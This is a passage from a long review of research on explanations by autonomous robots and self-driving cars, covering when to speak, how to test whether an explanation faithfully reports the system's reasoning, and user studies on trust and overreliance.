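| Obstacles | Every 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned path | Every 3 seconds | 3.74 |
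| Obstacles over a longer period and planned path | Every 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Only the difference between the second and third versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The third version changed both the amount of information and the frequency, so the study can't show which of them people disliked. Frequency is a likely reason, because at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, eight words take 3.2 seconds, longer than the gap between messages in any version.

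Sighted participants found the most frequent messages excessive, but the two visually impaired participants didn't report being overloaded. These two also found "near" more helpful than a distance in metres, while some sighted participants wanted exact numbers. Because only two participants were visually impaired, these differences need further research, but they show the risk of designing for blind users by testing sighted people in eye masks.

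The visually impaired participants also liked the robot's confident tone, and one said that it "wasn't guessing". But the robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and its detection software missed walls and support beams, which some participants bumped into. Someone who can't see the path has to rely on a message like "path clear ahead", whereas a sighted passenger can check it by looking through the windscreen, so the robot should say when it is unsure.

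### Explaining over a narrow link

An operator on a ship has time to read an explanation from an underwater vehicle, but sending it may be difficult. Radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so vehicles usually communicate by sound. Sound travels about 1.5 km a second in water, so a question to a vehicle 3 km away takes two seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another two.

Sound also carries little data. As an illustration, suppose the link carries 100 bits a second:

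| What the vehicle sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A message code and two measurements | 24 bits | 0.24 seconds |
| A sentence of 80 characters | 640 bits | 6.4 seconds |
| A small camera image | 400,000 bits | 67 minutes |

The vehicle could therefore send only the code and the measurements, and software on the ship could insert them into a prepared sentence: "I turned back because the current was 1.2 metres per second, above my limit of 1.0." This works only for reasons the designers have anticipated. In the formula for the value of speaking, the drawbacks now include the seconds during which the link can't carry anything else, such as an alarm.

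*Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis on robots for tasks such as underwater exploration and pipeline inspection, compares prepared sentences with text from language models. It also develops simplified models that imitate the vehicle's decision-making. If such a model ran on the ship, operators could get answers to "why?" and "why not?" questions without using the link to the vehicle. But these answers would be post-hoc, and they would be wrong wherever the model's decisions differed from the vehicle's.

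### Adapting to the user

No single rule for when to speak suits everyone. In *When2Talk*, the more people already trusted automated vehicles, the more they favoured the selective car's choices (a correlation of 0.79). Those with less trust wanted more confirmation that the car had noticed things. One participant suggested briefly acknowledging important events, delaying messages that weren't urgent, and offering an optional quieter setting.

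Designers can also try to predict when someone wants an explanation. In the *TimelyTale* study, passengers on real roads reported when they wanted an explanation and what they wanted to know, while sensors recorded the surroundings, the car's movements and the passengers' physical state. The car's movements and the passengers' bodily signals were key to predicting demand for explanations. A car can easily detect sudden braking, but it can measure bodily signals only if passengers accept sensors that monitor them.

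Robots might learn these preferences from feedback. *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (Robohub, 2025) describes plans for navigation robots that adjust their explanations as users respond. Choosing which feedback to learn from is difficult. A system that learned only from how drivers felt would have dropped "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", the message that kept the students in Koo and colleagues' study on the road.

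## How can one tell whether an explanation is accurate?

Suppose a car brakes because its software mistakes a life-size figure on a bus-stop poster for someone about to cross, and its screen shows "Braking for pedestrian". The message accurately gives the car's reason for braking, even though there is no pedestrian.

Three different errors can make an explanation misleading:

- **Perception error:** the system misperceives the world, as with the poster.
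- **Reporting error:** the explanation misreports the system. If a real pedestrian is waiting at the kerb but the car braked because it misread a speed-limit sign, the same message is true about the road and false about the car.
- **Reading error:** the user draws the wrong conclusion. A passenger might think the message means that the car has noticed everyone nearby, including a child on the other side of the street.

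An explanation is faithful if it contains no reporting error. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the decision directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that researchers rely on indirect tests, which are based on different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera (2024) reviewed 22 papers in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* and found that only half proposed a way to evaluate the explanations. Some of those measured accuracy, but user satisfaction, response time and word count were also common measures, and these can't show whether an explanation is accurate.

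### Comparing the explanation with the log

The quickest test is to look up the stated reason in the execution log. For example, if a car's explanation for braking is that it detected a pedestrian, but the log records no pedestrian at that moment, the explanation is false.

A match between an explanation and the log is limited evidence that the explanation is accurate, because the log may list a parked van, a red light and a speed limit at the same moment, and an explanation that named any of them would match. The test is also nearly circular for the methods in the review by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that generate explanations from robot logs, since the explanation will match the log even if the software picked the wrong entry. A match is stronger evidence for a BDI agent or a behaviour tree, whose log can record the condition that selected the action.

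Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, use Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation" to sort robots' explanations. Its rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. A log belongs on the lowest rung, because it shows only that pedestrians and braking occurred together. The question about a particular stop belongs on the highest:

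*P*(no braking if there had been no pedestrian | there was a pedestrian and the car braked)

To answer it, someone has to change something and run the system again.

### Removing the named cause

If a car's explanation for braking is that a pedestrian was ahead, an engineer can test it by erasing the pedestrian from the recorded images, or by rebuilding the scene in a simulator without them, and replaying the moment. If the car no longer brakes, the pedestrian was necessary for the braking. If it still brakes, either the explanation was wrong or something else would have been enough to stop the car.

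The erasure has to be complete, so for their tests on driving models, Manalu and colleagues chose editing software that also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glare of an erased car's taillights.

The test also needs a control, because a model may react to the editing itself. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained vision-language models to watch accident videos and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. In the frames before the collision, they then masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked. One version of the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was masked and 45.8% when a patch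 of background was masked. If Oh and Lee had masked only the causes, the first figure would have looked like evidence that the model responded to them.

According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. As a control, they remove what it identifies as unimportant, which should make little difference. Overall performance is an imprecise measure of whether the explanation for a single action is accurate, though, because a car can brake for the wrong reason and still arrive safely.

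Heat maps have done badly in tests of this kind. Besides the Breakout experiment, Atrey and colleagues studied a program that plays Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The heat maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. When the researchers froze, randomised or reset the score, or made it count down, the program played worse by an amount that depended on the change, so the display did influence it. But the score's brightness on the heat maps hardly changed, so it didn't show how each change would affect the program's play. The researchers also tested the idea that the program watches for enemies nearby. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

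### A worked count

In a hypothetical example, an engineer collects 100 braking events, and the car named one cause for each. The engineer replays each event without the named cause, then restores it and removes the other objects one at a time. The tests show that the car left out at most one necessary cause per event.

| | Another object was necessary | No other object was necessary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
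| Named cause was necessary | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Named cause was not necessary | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The two rates are

named cause necessary: (12 + 48) / 100 = 60%

a real cause unnamed: (12 + 25) / 100 = 37%

Only 48 explanations named a necessary cause and left none out. Twelve events had two necessary causes. For example, a car might brake for a pedestrian only because a van leaves it no room to steer around them. The explanation "Braking for pedestrian" would then be true but incomplete.

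In 15 events, the car still braked no matter which single object the engineer removed. The engineer then removed the named cause together with one other object, and in 9 of the 15 events the car no longer braked. Either object alone would have made the car brake in those 9, so the named cause was relevant but not necessary. The other 6 events remain unexplained, though the cause may be a fault inside the car.

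As a control, the engineer erases a litter bin or something equally irrelevant from each scene, and the car stops braking in 10% of them. If every edit has a 10% chance of disturbing the car in this way, the number *n* of named causes that were really necessary satisfies

*n* + 0.1 × (100 − *n*) = 60

so *n* is about 56. The 37% probably needs a larger correction, because the engineer tried several other objects in each event and every edit could disturb the car. With only 100 events, the 60% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

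Researchers have used the same two questions to train language models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that checks whether a factor influenced the model's decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, and rewards the model when the two answers agree.

### Changing a value inside the system

An engineer can test whether the car braked because it detected a "pedestrian" or "stopped vehicle" by lowering the car's internal score for that concept, leaving everything else unchanged and recomputing the action. If the recomputed action is to drive on, that score was necessary for the braking. Lowering the score in steps shows how sure the software had to be before the car braked. This test works even when there is no real object to erase from the scene, as with the phantom vehicle in CW-Net's traffic-cone episode.

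Because of leakage, the result doesn't prove that the score's label is accurate. The change can also create a state that never occurs in normal driving. For example, if the pedestrian score is set to zero while other parts of the network still represent a person walking, the network's response may not show how it usually works.

Researchers can also read internal values without changing them. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies systems that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. It uses small classifiers, called probes, to read the intervention type from the network's internal values, then compares that type with the one stated in the written reasoning. A mismatch is a warning sign, but a match is weaker evidence because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

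### Predicting new actions from the explanation

A good explanation of a system's behaviour should help someone predict what the system will do in situations the explanation didn't describe. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, using Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three programs with different rewards. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one lost points for attacking monsters.

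A language model wrote explanations of the programs' behaviour in 41 scenarios. For each explanation, the same model proposed five changes to the scenario and used the explanation to predict the program's action after each change. The researchers then ran the program to see what it did.

| How the explanation was produced | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 14% | 0.99 |
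| With explanation tools | 17% | 0.99 |
| With tools, then a general review of the draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| With tools, then a test of individual claims | 46% | 0.97 |

To test a claim, the software changed the game and ran the program again. For example, if a draft said that the program made a pickaxe to get iron, the software could remove the iron and check whether the program still made a pickaxe. Asking the language model to reconsider its draft without such tests hardly helped.

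Even the best method led to wrong predictions more than half the time. The scores are not entirely comparable, because explanations that make a few simple claims get easier tests. Kim and colleagues caution that "verified" claims have passed only particular tests and may not hold in general.

Correct predictions can come from general knowledge instead of the explanation. In another experiment, a language model with no tools to examine a classifier explained how it predicted whether offenders would reoffend. The explanations scored 0.78, where random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the number of previous crimes, and the score fell to 0.54. The language model had apparently described how such a classifier would normally work. A program with unusual goals, like the one that avoids attacking monsters, is harder to predict from general knowledge.

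A rule can also predict a system's actions without giving their cause. "The car brakes near schools" may be a reliable prediction even if the car responds only to the children there.

A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a policy, such as a decision tree that people can read. Researchers usually score a surrogate by how often it chooses the same action as the policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) shows that this score can be misleading. In Ms. Pac-Man, one surrogate agreed with the original policy 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, another agreed only 54.7% of the time but played slightly better than the original. Although that tree played well, someone reading it would not learn how the original policy makes decisions.

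A surrogate can easily reach high agreement with a system that nearly always does the same thing. If a car brakes 5% of the time, a surrogate that never predicts braking agrees with it 95% of the time but can't explain any of the braking. *ReShap* (2026) had to omit one type of surrogate for one agent in both games because the recordings contained fewer than two distinct actions. Testers should therefore score braking separately and compare the surrogate with one that always picks the most common action.

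### Planting a known cause

Testers can also plant a cause for a system's decision and check whether the explanation reveals it. The chatbot experiments did this with hints. For agents that act over time, the planted cause can be a goal.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man programs, each with a different goal, to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive or lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the programs' decisions and asked which goal each program was pursuing. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

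| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the program's decisions in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map | 22.5% |

When participants saw heat maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The reward forecasts worked well mainly for the program that tried to lose a life, since it was the only one with negative rewards. Participants were often overconfident, and when they saw descriptions of the next action, their more confident answers were correct less often.

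The experiment can't distinguish inaccurate explanations from accurate ones that people misread. Towers and colleagues suggest that a heat map may correctly show what influenced the network but still mislead people who expect a different pattern.

A planted cause can test an explanation only if the system actually uses it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained software agents on prompts in which superficial cues tended to accompany the need for a certain tool. The agents learned to follow the cues, but this largely stopped when the correlation fell below about 80%. A tester who planted a weaker cue might therefore fault an explanation for omitting a cause that the agent never used. The tester can avoid this by first removing the cue and checking that the behaviour changes.

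Explanations of an agent's intermediate goals are harder to test. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers know an agent's next action and the reward it was trained on, but have no objective way to determine its "true" intermediate goal. They would have to label one by hand, and the label could be wrong.

### Similarity to human explanations

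Many papers on driving models score explanations by comparing them with sentences written by people. *DriveBLIP2* (2025) uses BLEU, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE scores. According to *TS-VLM* (2025), BLEU measures how many short word sequences in the generated text also appear in the reference text. METEOR, a related score, also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches.

Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian, and the reference explanation is "The car stops because a pedestrian is crossing". The false explanation "The car stops because a cyclist is crossing" shares seven of its eight words and five of its seven word pairs with the reference. The true explanation "It brakes for someone on foot" shares none, so it gets a much lower BLEU score.

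Even a score that captured meaning perfectly would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the people who write the reference explanations usually see the road but not the car's decision process. A high score therefore shows that the explanation resembles what an onlooker would say. In the bus-stop example, an onlooker might write that the car stopped for no reason, and the faithful explanation would then score badly.

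Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that DriveLM, a model trained on driving questions, did far better than other models on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. DriveLM had mostly learned the expected format, and it fell behind GPT-4o and the largest Qwen2-VL model when an AI model graded the answers with detailed instructions. But AI grading has similar limits, since GPT-4o's answers to open-ended driving questions kept about 95% of their score when it received no image. Those models are now old, but newer ones are presumably at least as good at writing plausible answers without the image.

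### Do the results carry over to rare situations?

Suppose 5 of the engineer's 100 braking events involved ambulances or roadworks. The named cause might have been necessary in 59 of the 95 ordinary events (62%) but only 1 of the 5 unusual ones (20%). The overall rate of 60% does not show this difference. Five events are also too few to measure it, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 72%.

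Test data often have the same imbalance. Xie and colleagues started with a set of driving questions in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of those about the car's next movement, so they selected a more balanced set. They also degraded the images with fog, snow, camera failures and other problems. People's accuracy fell sharply, while most models' accuracy barely changed, apparently because many of their answers relied on general knowledge. Some models' answers noted that the image was too unclear, but usually only when the question mentioned the problem. An explanation may therefore sound as certain in fog as in clear weather.

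Simulators can supply more unusual events. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasoning and actions consistent, and found that this also improved consistency in artificial scenes unlike its training data. But consistency alone doesn't show that the model's stated reasoning caused its actions.

For simple systems, software can calculate how far an explanation applies. *STACHE* (2025) uses the policy itself, not a surrogate, to find the region of all situations connected to the current one in which the policy would take the same action. It also finds the smallest changes that would lead to a different action. In skilled policies, these regions were narrow for actions that need precision, such as picking something up, and wider for general navigation. An explanation tested during a precise manoeuvre may therefore stop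 applying after a small change. The method requires a set of situations that a computer can search exhaustively, which rules out raw camera images.

### One module or the whole vehicle

A test of the planner shows only whether the explanation is right about the planner. In CW-Net's cyclist episode, a separate emergency procedure stopped the car. Suppose explanations name the planner's real reason in 90% of stops, and the planner's command operates the brakes in 80%. If the two are independent, the explanation is right about both the planner and the source of the braking in only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of stops. The other stops may well be the most dangerous, since emergency systems act when the planner has failed to.

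Sometimes a system's design alone is enough to rule out its explanation as the cause of a decision. Manalu and colleagues left the driving model OmniDrive out of their experiments because the part that plans its path doesn't receive the text of its reasoning, so editing that text can't change the path.

To test an explanation of the whole vehicle's behavior, engineers need a log of which module sent the command the brakes carried out, and they need to replay the event with every module running. If they remove the pedestrian only from the planner's input, the planner may decide to drive on while the emergency system still detects the pedestrian and stops the car as before.

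## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An accurate explanation may not help a safety driver. To find out whether it does, researchers have to study the driver as well as the system.

### What researchers measure

Suppose a self-driving car shows its safety driver a reason for every manoeuvre. Researchers could look for a benefit in several places:

| Measure | How researchers could test it |
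|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask the driver whether the explanations were clear and complete |
| Trust | Ask how confident the driver is in the car |
| Prediction | Pause a recording and ask what the car will do next |
| Task performance | Count collisions or time the trip |
| Correct reliance | Check whether the driver steps in when the car is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right |

Researchers can measure satisfaction and trust with a questionnaire alone. The other measures require a task that people can succeed or fail at, so they take more work to collect.

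*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposed questionnaires for satisfaction and trust that later studies adopted. In the satisfaction questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail". To choose the statements, the researchers asked 35 specialists at a DARPA meeting which ones were essential or useful. To test whether the questionnaire could distinguish good explanations from bad ones, they had eight students and junior researchers use it to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance in such a small group.

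The bad explanations were short, contained irrelevant details and included some false statements, so we can't tell from the test whether the raters noticed the falsehoods or just disliked the writing. A detailed, fluent and false explanation might have scored well, and language models can easily write one.

Satisfaction and performance can diverge for other reasons too. People often overestimate how well they understand a complicated system, although asking them to explain it in their own words can correct this. Conversely, Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people could control a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked. They recommend using more than one method to find out what users believe.

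Trust scores are harder to interpret because a successful explanation can lower them. The trust questionnaire in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of this work, includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". If an explanation has just taught a safety driver that the car ignores cyclists, the driver should strongly disagree with that statement, which would lower the trust score.

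### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Contrastive answers are shorter than full ones, as the coffee example showed. Winikoff also tested whether they help people. In an online survey, participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did. One group also read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none.

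Winikoff received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who had failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. That left 104 people, or about 35 per group. The table shows their median trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.5 |

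(The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in one order in one place and in the opposite order in another.)

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who read full ones, but neither group trusted them significantly more than people who received no explanation.

Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less positive about this than people who had read nothing. Contrastive explanations had no such effect. At the end of the survey, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation for each scenario. In those same two scenarios, they preferred the full explanation, even though it had apparently made some readers doubt the system.

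One of the two scenarios suggests why preferences varied. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. It answered a question that a reader who had never thought of tossing the pancake would not have asked. People preferred the contrastive version in two other scenarios and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

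Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. He also cites an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations contained things people already knew. The drone result may have a more ordinary cause, since one of the drone's full explanations seems to have named the wrong task.

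The results for single scenarios are less certain than those for trust. Winikoff corrected for comparing three groups, but apparently not for testing six scenarios. A simple, strict correction is to multiply the p-values by six, which raises the two for belief in correct behaviour from about 0.01 to 0.06 and 0.07. Contrastive explanations also improved people's sense of understanding in one of the six scenarios. If the explanations had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

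The exclusions raise another doubt, because Winikoff left 27 people out of the analysis based on their answers about trust, which was the outcome being compared. Someone whose trust really changed between scenarios might have looked inconsistent and been excluded.

Reading about a drone is also very different from supervising one. The participants had no task, could read at their own pace and lost nothing by misjudging the system. They hadn't asked a question, so Winikoff had to choose the foil for them. Some of the trust they reported came from existing attitudes, since it correlated with their trust in technology in general (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone). Because Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, the survey can't show whether any of the explanations would have helped people recognize an untrustworthy one.

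### Novices and experts building a house

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, had each participant build a house of 89 parts in the computer game Minecraft with the help of a simulated robot. The robot gathered and crafted materials, but only the human could build. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees, which check a few facts about the situation to select an action.

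The researchers compared three displays. One gave no explanation, one showed a short phrase stating the outcome of the robot's decision, and one showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted. With all three, participants could also see the game from the robot's point of view.

In a first experiment, 48 people only watched the game, which stopped every two minutes for questions about the scene, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. Neither explanation helped people describe the scene, which they could see anyway. Both helped them understand how the robot made decisions, and the tree also helped them predict the robot's next actions.

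In the second experiment, 30 people built the house in the game once with each display. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree, which had been best for prediction, didn't make them faster than no explanation did. Experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own next step.

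Yet novices and experts gave similar ratings. On average, people considered the robot with the tree more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. If Paleja and colleagues had relied only on questionnaires, they might have recommended the tree to everyone, even though it slowed experts down.

The experts probably needed less help because a cooperative robot did roughly what they expected. They therefore lost time looking at the display and learned little from it. The watchers in the first experiment had nothing else to do, so they had time to study the tree.

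These groups are small, and the researchers separated novices from experts only after seeing building times fall into two clusters. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and no participant was older than 23. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, with only four possible outcomes each, so every explanation was accurate. A hospital robot's policy would be harder to display, and some of its explanations would be wrong.

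### Overreliance

An explanation can also make people follow a system when they shouldn't. Most experiments on this overreliance use a program that gives advice while a person makes the decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school test questions with advice from a program that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when the program showed only its confidence in the advice.

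Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study at Microsoft in which 11 AI professionals examined a model using popular charts that show what it has learned. The charts helped some of them spot missing data, but many misread them or trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered the charts so that they made no sense. Some participants invented stories to account for the oddities. A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion.

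Upol Ehsan, who helped build the program that comments on its moves in Frogger, became interested in explanations during a test ride in an Uber self-driving car. A screen showing hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue was meant to calm passengers, but it made the ride feel stranger to Ehsan. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed people robots that explained their moves in different ways. People with and without a background in AI put unwarranted trust in a robot that displayed only numbers, although the numbers gave no reason for its moves. The numbers were not designed to deceive, and an engineer who put raw values on a dashboard for openness could create the same unwarranted trust.

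Some designs reduce overreliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people stop and think, for instance by having them decide for themselves before they saw the program's suggestion. People who used these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation, but participants liked these designs least.

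In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. In easier mazes, where people could check the answer without help, explanations made little difference.

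### Do these results apply to moving systems?

Findings about systems that give advice apply only in part to autonomous systems. Paleja and colleagues point out that an adviser only recommends, while a robot acts on the world directly. People have to act to follow advice, but a safety driver goes along with the car's decisions by doing nothing, and has to notice a mistake and intervene within seconds. Overreliance is therefore probably more likely with a self-driving car than with a system that gives advice.

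The remedies also transfer badly. A car can't delay showing its decision until its safety driver has decided whether to brake. But an operator approving a drone's route before take-off, or someone reviewing a software agent's plan, has time to decide before seeing the system's choice.

The maze result is more promising for vehicles, because a passenger can check an explanation such as "Braking for pedestrian" by glancing through the windscreen. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most when they point to something the user can see, although participants in the maze experiments were stationary.

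People can rely too much on a moving machine. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot lead people to a room and then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot when the alarm went off, even though half of them had just seen it navigate badly. The robot didn't explain its choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have reduced or increased their overreliance. On the test track, CW-Net's explanations made a safety driver more cautious around a cyclist, so explanations can also reduce overreliance.

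### When more trust is a gain

Whether higher trust is a success depends on how often the system is right and how serious its mistakes are, but many studies treat it as a success.

Suppose a car handles a share *p* of situations correctly. If the driver steps in needlessly, the cost is *n*, and if the driver fails to correct a mistake, the cost is *m*. An explanation now persuades the driver to leave the car alone in an extra share *d* of situations, regardless of whether the car is right. The expected cost per situation changes by

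*d* × [(1 − *p*) × *m* − *p* × *n*]

With the invented values *p* = 0.95, *n* = 1, *m* = 100 and *d* = 0.1, the change is

0.1 × [0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1] = +0.405

The extra trust does more harm than good, even though the car is right 95% of the time. With the outcomes weighted this way, the extra trust would help overall only if the car were right more than about 99% of the time.

Now suppose a better explanation helps the driver tell the two cases apart. The driver leaves the car alone 10 percentage points more often when it is right and 10 points less often when it is wrong:

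| Effect of the explanation | How often the driver leaves the car alone | Cost per situation |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in every situation | +10 points | +0.405 |
| More trust when the car is right, less when it is wrong | +9 points | −0.595 |

The driver steps in less often in both cases, by almost the same amount. Drivers asked about their overall trust could easily give the same answer for both explanations, even though one is harmful and the other valuable. Researchers can tell the explanations apart only if the car sometimes makes mistakes during the experiment and they record what the driver does each time.

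Hoffman and colleagues recommend asking users about their trust repeatedly, for example after each explanation, because a user may trust a system for one task and distrust it for another, and a single strange mistake can destroy justified trust. Most trust questionnaires are given only at the end of an experiment, as if trust were fixed.

### Scoring an explanation by what the listener does

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) scores explanations by how well a listener acts on them. In the study's game, one person sees the whole map of a maze-like dungeon containing a treasure and writes a message to a partner, who sees only the area nearby.

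Fifty people wrote messages for 24 maps, which gave 1,200 in total. A language model translated each message into guidance that a simulated player could follow, such as which way to turn at a landmark. If the guidance failed, the simulated player asked for a new translation. The researchers combined the results into a score:

score = −*α* × average number of new translations − *β* × length of the shortest successful route + *γ* × share of attempts that succeeded

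The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* set how much each part counts. For every map, the researchers picked three messages, one each with a high, medium and low score, and tested them on people.

Fifty people rated how helpful the messages were. Their ratings followed the scores closely, and the scores predicted them far better than word count did. Another fifty people searched for the treasure without a message, and 150 searched with one. Messages shortened the search by 7.7 steps on average. Among people who received messages, each increase in score from low to medium or from medium to high shortened the search by about 3.7 more steps.

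People consistently rated better messages higher, but how much those messages shortened the search varied from map to map. Routes averaged 25 steps when the message included instructions, such as to go up and then turn at a wall, and 34 steps when it didn't, as in "top-left corner".

The comparison between messages is stronger than the comparison with no message, because the people who searched without a message took part in a separate experiment. The messages were also directions written by humans, not a robot's explanations of its own behaviour.

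The approach could still suit robots. When the hospital robot turns back from the blocked corridor, its software could simulate what the nurse would do after hearing "Replanning route" or "A bed is blocking the east corridor". Only the second message would lead the nurse to move the bed.

Such a score needs a separate check for faithfulness. False directions to a treasure usually send people the wrong way, so they score badly. A false reason for a robot's action may still score well. If a car warned of a pedestrian when it had actually lost its position on the map, the safety driver might still take the wheel at the right moment. The explanation would then score well, but an engineer who read it afterwards would look for the wrong fault.

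### How often researchers test explanations on users

Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018. Of these, 59% included a user study, 9% used only computed measures, and 32% had no evaluation. Most of the user studies involved fairly simple scenarios.

Eighteen of the 22 papers in the more recent review by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues used only simulated robots. Only one of the 11 papers that proposed a way to evaluate explanations used a physical robot.

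Even these figures probably overstate how often papers evaluate their explanations. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues left out papers that scored low on a ten-question quality checklist, and one question was whether the paper had a method for evaluating its explanations. Papers without one were therefore less likely to be included in the review.

Simulation lets researchers repeat a dangerous situation safely with many people. But a participant at a screen doesn't feel the car brake, and can concentrate on the explanation more than a nurse who is also looking after a patient.

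### Where benefits have appeared

Explanations have helped when they gave people information they didn't have and could still use. The Minecraft novices benefited from a short phrase about the robot's decision, and the treasure hunters benefited from directions through a maze they couldn't see. The Minecraft experts already knew most of what they needed, so the same displays distracted them. A designer could let experienced users turn explanations off, or show explanations only when the robot does something unusual.

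More detailed explanations have helped people who had time to study them. The decision tree helped people who were only watching make better predictions, and the causal explanations of StarCraft II did the same for people who watched clips. These results don't justify showing a diagram to someone who is driving.

The right kind of explanation also depends on what the user has to do with it. *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, compared several types of explanation for self-driving cars in a study with 101 participants. According to Winikoff's summary, contrastive explanations didn't improve people's understanding more than plain answers to "why?", but they did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Contrastive explanations therefore suit an accident investigator, who has to compare what a car did with what it could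 have done.

Similarly, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study with 286 participants, compared six ways of explaining a machine-learning system against giving no explanation, and reported benefits from counterfactuals. In the study by Gyevnar and colleagues, people who rated explanations of driving liked counterfactuals slightly less than other kinds. However, the tasks were different, and people's preferences among driving explanations are weak evidence of which kind would help someone work with an AI system.

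People may also benefit from being able to ask about whatever is still unclear. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), people understood a self-driving car's decisions better with interactive written explanations than when they only observed the decisions, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from being able to ask. A passenger has time to ask questions during the ride, and an operator can ask them after the mission, but a safety driver whose car is heading for a cyclist needs a warning first.

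## What did defence research programmes build and find?

Military operators often question a machine after one mission to decide how to use it on the next. For example, they want to know why a drone took a particular route and whether it will cope with different terrain. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded twelve research teams to work on such questions. The programme also covered data-analysis software that recommends what an intelligence analyst should look at.

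### What DARPA asked for

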